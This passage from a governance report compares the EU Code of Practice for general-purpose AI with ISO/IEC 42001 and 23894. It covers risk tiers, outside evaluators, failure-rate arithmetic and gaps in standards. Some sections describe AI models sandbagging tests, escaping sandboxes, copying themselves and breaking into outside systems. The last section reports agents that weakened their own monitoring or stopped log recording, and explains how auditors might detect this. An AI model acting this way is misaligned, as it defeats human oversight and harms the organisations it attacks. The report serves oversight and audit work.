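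Article 40(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40*, obliges the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay", but for general-purpose models only "as applicable". The Commission can argue that this lets it wait. Even if it acts soon, 2030 is a realistic date for citing the first standard for general-purpose models. The first standard for high-risk systems took 41 months from request in May 2023 to citation in October 2026. If a request for general-purpose models followed in January 2027 and the work took equally long, the citation would come in June 2030.

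### What the Code requires beyond a management system

Signatories must always analyse four named risks:

- The model could help people to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- People could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model.
- The model could make large-scale cyberattacks easier.
- The model could help to manipulate large populations or important decision-makers.

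The table compares the main requirements of the Code with the two ISO/IEC standards. The last column assumes a typical certified management system that covers model development.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Safety and security chapter | What a certified system already supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of risks | The organisation identifies its own, with lists of sources as help | The four named risks, plus any others the developer finds | A procedure and a risk register, but perhaps none of the four |
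| Limits | Criteria of the organisation's choice | Measurable risk tiers, with at least one that the model has not reached | A procedure for setting and approving criteria |
| Tests | Methods and pass marks of the organisation's choice | State-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing | Test plans and records |
| Outside assessment | None required; certification is optional | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | An outside audit of procedures, without tests of the model |
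| Incidents | A plan for informing users; correction of causes | A first report to the authorities within 2 to 15 days | An incident log and a correction procedure |
| Responsibility | Assigned roles and a management review | Four separate responsibilities, up to board level | Most roles, internal audits and meeting records |

#### Risk tiers

A risk tier describes a level of risk, mainly through what the model can do. The developer has to set the tiers in its safety and security framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. An entry might read:

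> A model reaches tier 3 for cyber offence if it takes over at least one of 20 well-defended test networks without human help. Our current model has taken over none. We will treat a new model as having reached this tier if it completes three quarters of the steps on any network, because customers may later give it better tools. At this tier, we will give access only to customers we have vetted.

The three-quarters rule is a safety margin. The Code requires it because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities and safeguards can fail. The developer may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. When it releases the model, it must explain this judgement in a report to the AI Office and say under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The report therefore resembles a safety case (see Section 7).

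The developer sets the limits itself, as under ISO/IEC 42001, but it has to justify them to an authority and normally publish a summary.

#### Evaluators and auditors

The Code suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most model evaluations. By comparison, a whole certification audit takes 13 auditor days for an AI producer with 175 people working on AI, according to the figures in Section 4. Business days and auditor days aren't equivalent, because several evaluators may work on the same day, but the auditors don't have time to repeat the evaluations.

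A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty. Evaluators must not depend financially on the developer. The Code doesn't specify whether a fee for the evaluation creates such dependence, so the conflict of interest described in Section 7 may remain.

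#### The four responsibilities of Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. It also describes an arrangement that normally meets this requirement. A board committee oversees the process. The executives in charge of research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive who is not in charge of research or products, such as a chief risk officer, must monitor that work. A head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the process works.

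ISO/IEC 42001 also requires management to assign roles, but it would let the head of research accept the residual risk of a model they wanted to release. Under Measure 8.1, a colleague without that interest would monitor the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for the measure and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. A certified developer could use the checklist to revise its existing list of roles, which would be much easier than building an evaluation programme.

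The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that evidence of how well AI risk management works in practice is still limited. It is therefore not yet clear whether the Code's stricter requirements have made models safer.

### Why an open-ended model is harder to assess

The ranking company starts its risk assessment from what its software is for. It knows who applies for jobs and what happens to people with low scores, so it can list most hazards in advance. The developer of the language model can't do this because customers keep finding new uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 mainly address AI with narrower uses. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends looking at incidents involving similar systems, but this doesn't help with an event that has never happened. The developer can work backwards from a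 possible harm, such as a power cut, and ask how the model might contribute, but it will still miss harms that nobody has imagined.

#### Missing failure rates

Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't test an aircraft for that long, so they combine the known failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

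1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

or one in ten billion. Developers of AI models have no comparable figures for their safeguards, many of which are too new to have a track record. The safeguards may not be independent either. If one language model checks the answers of another, the same trick may deceive both, and multiplying their failure rates would make the combination look far safer than it is.

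Testing the whole model doesn't solve this. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 10,000 tests, the limit is

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, the test results are compatible with almost 300 failures a day. That figure assumes the tests resemble real use.

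Developers therefore rely on capability thresholds, like the tier in the example above. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability shows that harm is possible but does not measure the risk, which also depends on who has access to the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Thresholds also work poorly for fundamental rights. Discrimination is not among the four named risks, so the developer could handle all four well and its model could still misread the CVs of older applicants.

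Some developers compare a new model's risk with that of models already on sale. Many small increases can then add up. If each new model is allowed 10% more risk than the last, the risk after five models is

1.10⁵ ≈ 1.61

times the original level, although no single step looked large. The Code limits this by requiring a full assessment of any newer model that developers use as a reference, but models from before July 2025 can serve as references without one.

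#### Changes between audits

A developer may release several models between annual audits. A model's capabilities can also grow without new training, for example when the developer gives it more tools or more computing time for each answer. Under the Code, if such a change undermines the earlier safety judgement, the developer must reassess the model before the change goes on the market. The developer must also normally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

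More frequent tests help only if they reveal what the model can do. Small differences in a task's wording can change the result, and a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. The Code therefore requires evaluators to try to bring out a model's full abilities at least as well as a likely attacker could.

#### Risks before release

High-risk systems undergo conformity assessment before sale, on the assumption that the main danger comes afterwards. A highly capable model could cause harm earlier, while its developer is testing it or staff are using it internally. It might attack outside computers or copy itself onto them. The Code treats models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees, and requires safeguards such as sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems.

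ISO/IEC 42001 suits this problem better than a product standard because it can cover everything the organisation does with AI. But a scope limited to commercial services would leave out internal research, and announcements of certificates held by leading AI laboratories don't always state the scope (see Section 4). The legal position before release is also uncertain. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Code's early safeguards are only voluntary.

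### Adding the missing controls to ISO/IEC 42001

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that it already has room for all of this, because an organisation can add its own controls, as the ranking company did when it ruled out automatic rejection. The developer's statement of applicability could contain these entries:

| Added control | Reason | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run in a sandbox during tests | An agent could attack outside systems | Network settings, approved exceptions and the results of attempted break-outs |
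| Every new model undergoes evaluation for the four named risks | A new model may have unexpected abilities | Dated reports and randomly selected test records |
| The chief risk officer can stop a release | The head of research has an interest in releasing the model | Minutes of past decisions, including refusals |

This is a good way to organise the work. The developer can use its existing document control, internal audits and correction procedure. Under the Code, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards as far as these cover its provisions. Once a control is in the statement of applicability, the certification auditors can also check whether the developer follows it.

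But another developer could leave out all three controls based on its own risk assessment and receive a certificate with the same title. Auditors may also be unable to judge the quality of an evaluation. They need only one year of experience related to AI, whereas the Code gives a doctorate or three years of work in a directly relevant field as examples of suitable qualifications for evaluators. ISO/IEC 42001 can support compliance with the Code if controls are added, but the certificate alone does not show that a developer complies.

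### Proposals for new standards

Researchers have written most of the proposals for advanced models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues, adapts established methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, build on ISO/IEC 23894 and the voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards institute. Of these proposals, their profile comes closest to extending the ISO guidance, but it is still only a researchers' proposal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) what a developer's framework under the Code could look like. The example also draws on SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

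In their April 2026 paper, Ziosi and colleagues sort unsolved problems by cause and deliberately offer no solutions. This sorting helps to show what a standard could cover now. They see no consensus yet on how to keep capability tests valid as models improve, so a detailed standard on this could soon be wrong. They see poor implementation as the main problem in listing foreseeable misuse, so a standard could already require developers to list it properly.

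ISO and the IEC have related projects, but Nannini and colleagues found no publicly announced project of SC 42 specifically on AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. They reported these stages in April 2026:

| Project | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, revision | Vocabulary, possibly including terms for agents | In progress |
| ISO/IEC 42102, with JTC 21 | A classification of AI capabilities | Committee draft |
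| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft sent to a vote in November 2025 |

None of these projects treats a chain of actions as the main source of risk. Suppose an employer uses three agents. The first sets aside CVs it can't read well, the second invites applicants from the remaining CVs, and the third rejects everyone who has no invitation after 14 days. Each agent follows its instructions, but together they reject people whose CVs nobody has assessed. If the agents come from different providers, three separate risk assessments may all miss the problem. Nannini and colleagues argue that neither ISO/IEC 42005 nor the Act explains how to assess such a chain.

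Governments have started work on AI agents outside ISO and the IEC. NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and Singapore has published a national governance framework for agents. If these efforts continue separately, developers may face several incompatible sets of rules before SC 42 has a draft.

### What an audit could have found in the 2026 incidents

In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In other cases, agents had weakened the monitoring that was meant to keep them under control. An audit of the management system could have found some of the conditions that make such incidents possible, provided that internal testing was within its scope:

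| Question | What an auditor could find | What an auditor would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Could an agent leave the test environment? | No risk assessment, or an internet connection that nobody approved | An unknown software flaw that only the agent discovers |
| Could an agent weaken its monitoring? | Access rights that let it change the settings | Its tendency to treat a routine instruction as permission |
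| Would staff notice? | Alerts that nobody had read for weeks | Actions that the monitoring did not record |
| Did the developer learn from near misses? | Earlier break-out attempts without any correction | Attempts that nobody recognised as such |

An auditor needs no special knowledge of language models to make the findings in the middle column. They can ask who approved an internet connection just as they would ask who approved a fairness test. If the developer had corrected these faults, some incidents might not have happened or might have done less harm.

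The agents' tendencies are much harder to find. Suppose an agent switches off its monitoring in one of 10,000 test runs. An auditor who samples 50 logs will almost certainly miss that run, and even its log may look normal, because the agent could have stopped the recording. As in the PIP case, the auditor needs to compare the logs with independent records, such as a network operator's data on outgoing connections. To find the tendency before it causes harm, evaluators have to test the model in situations designed to provoke it.

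ISO/IEC 42001 sets no deadline for reporting an incident to an authority. Under the Code, a developer must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. At the next visit, an auditor can compare the dates of these reports with the date of the first internal message about the breach.
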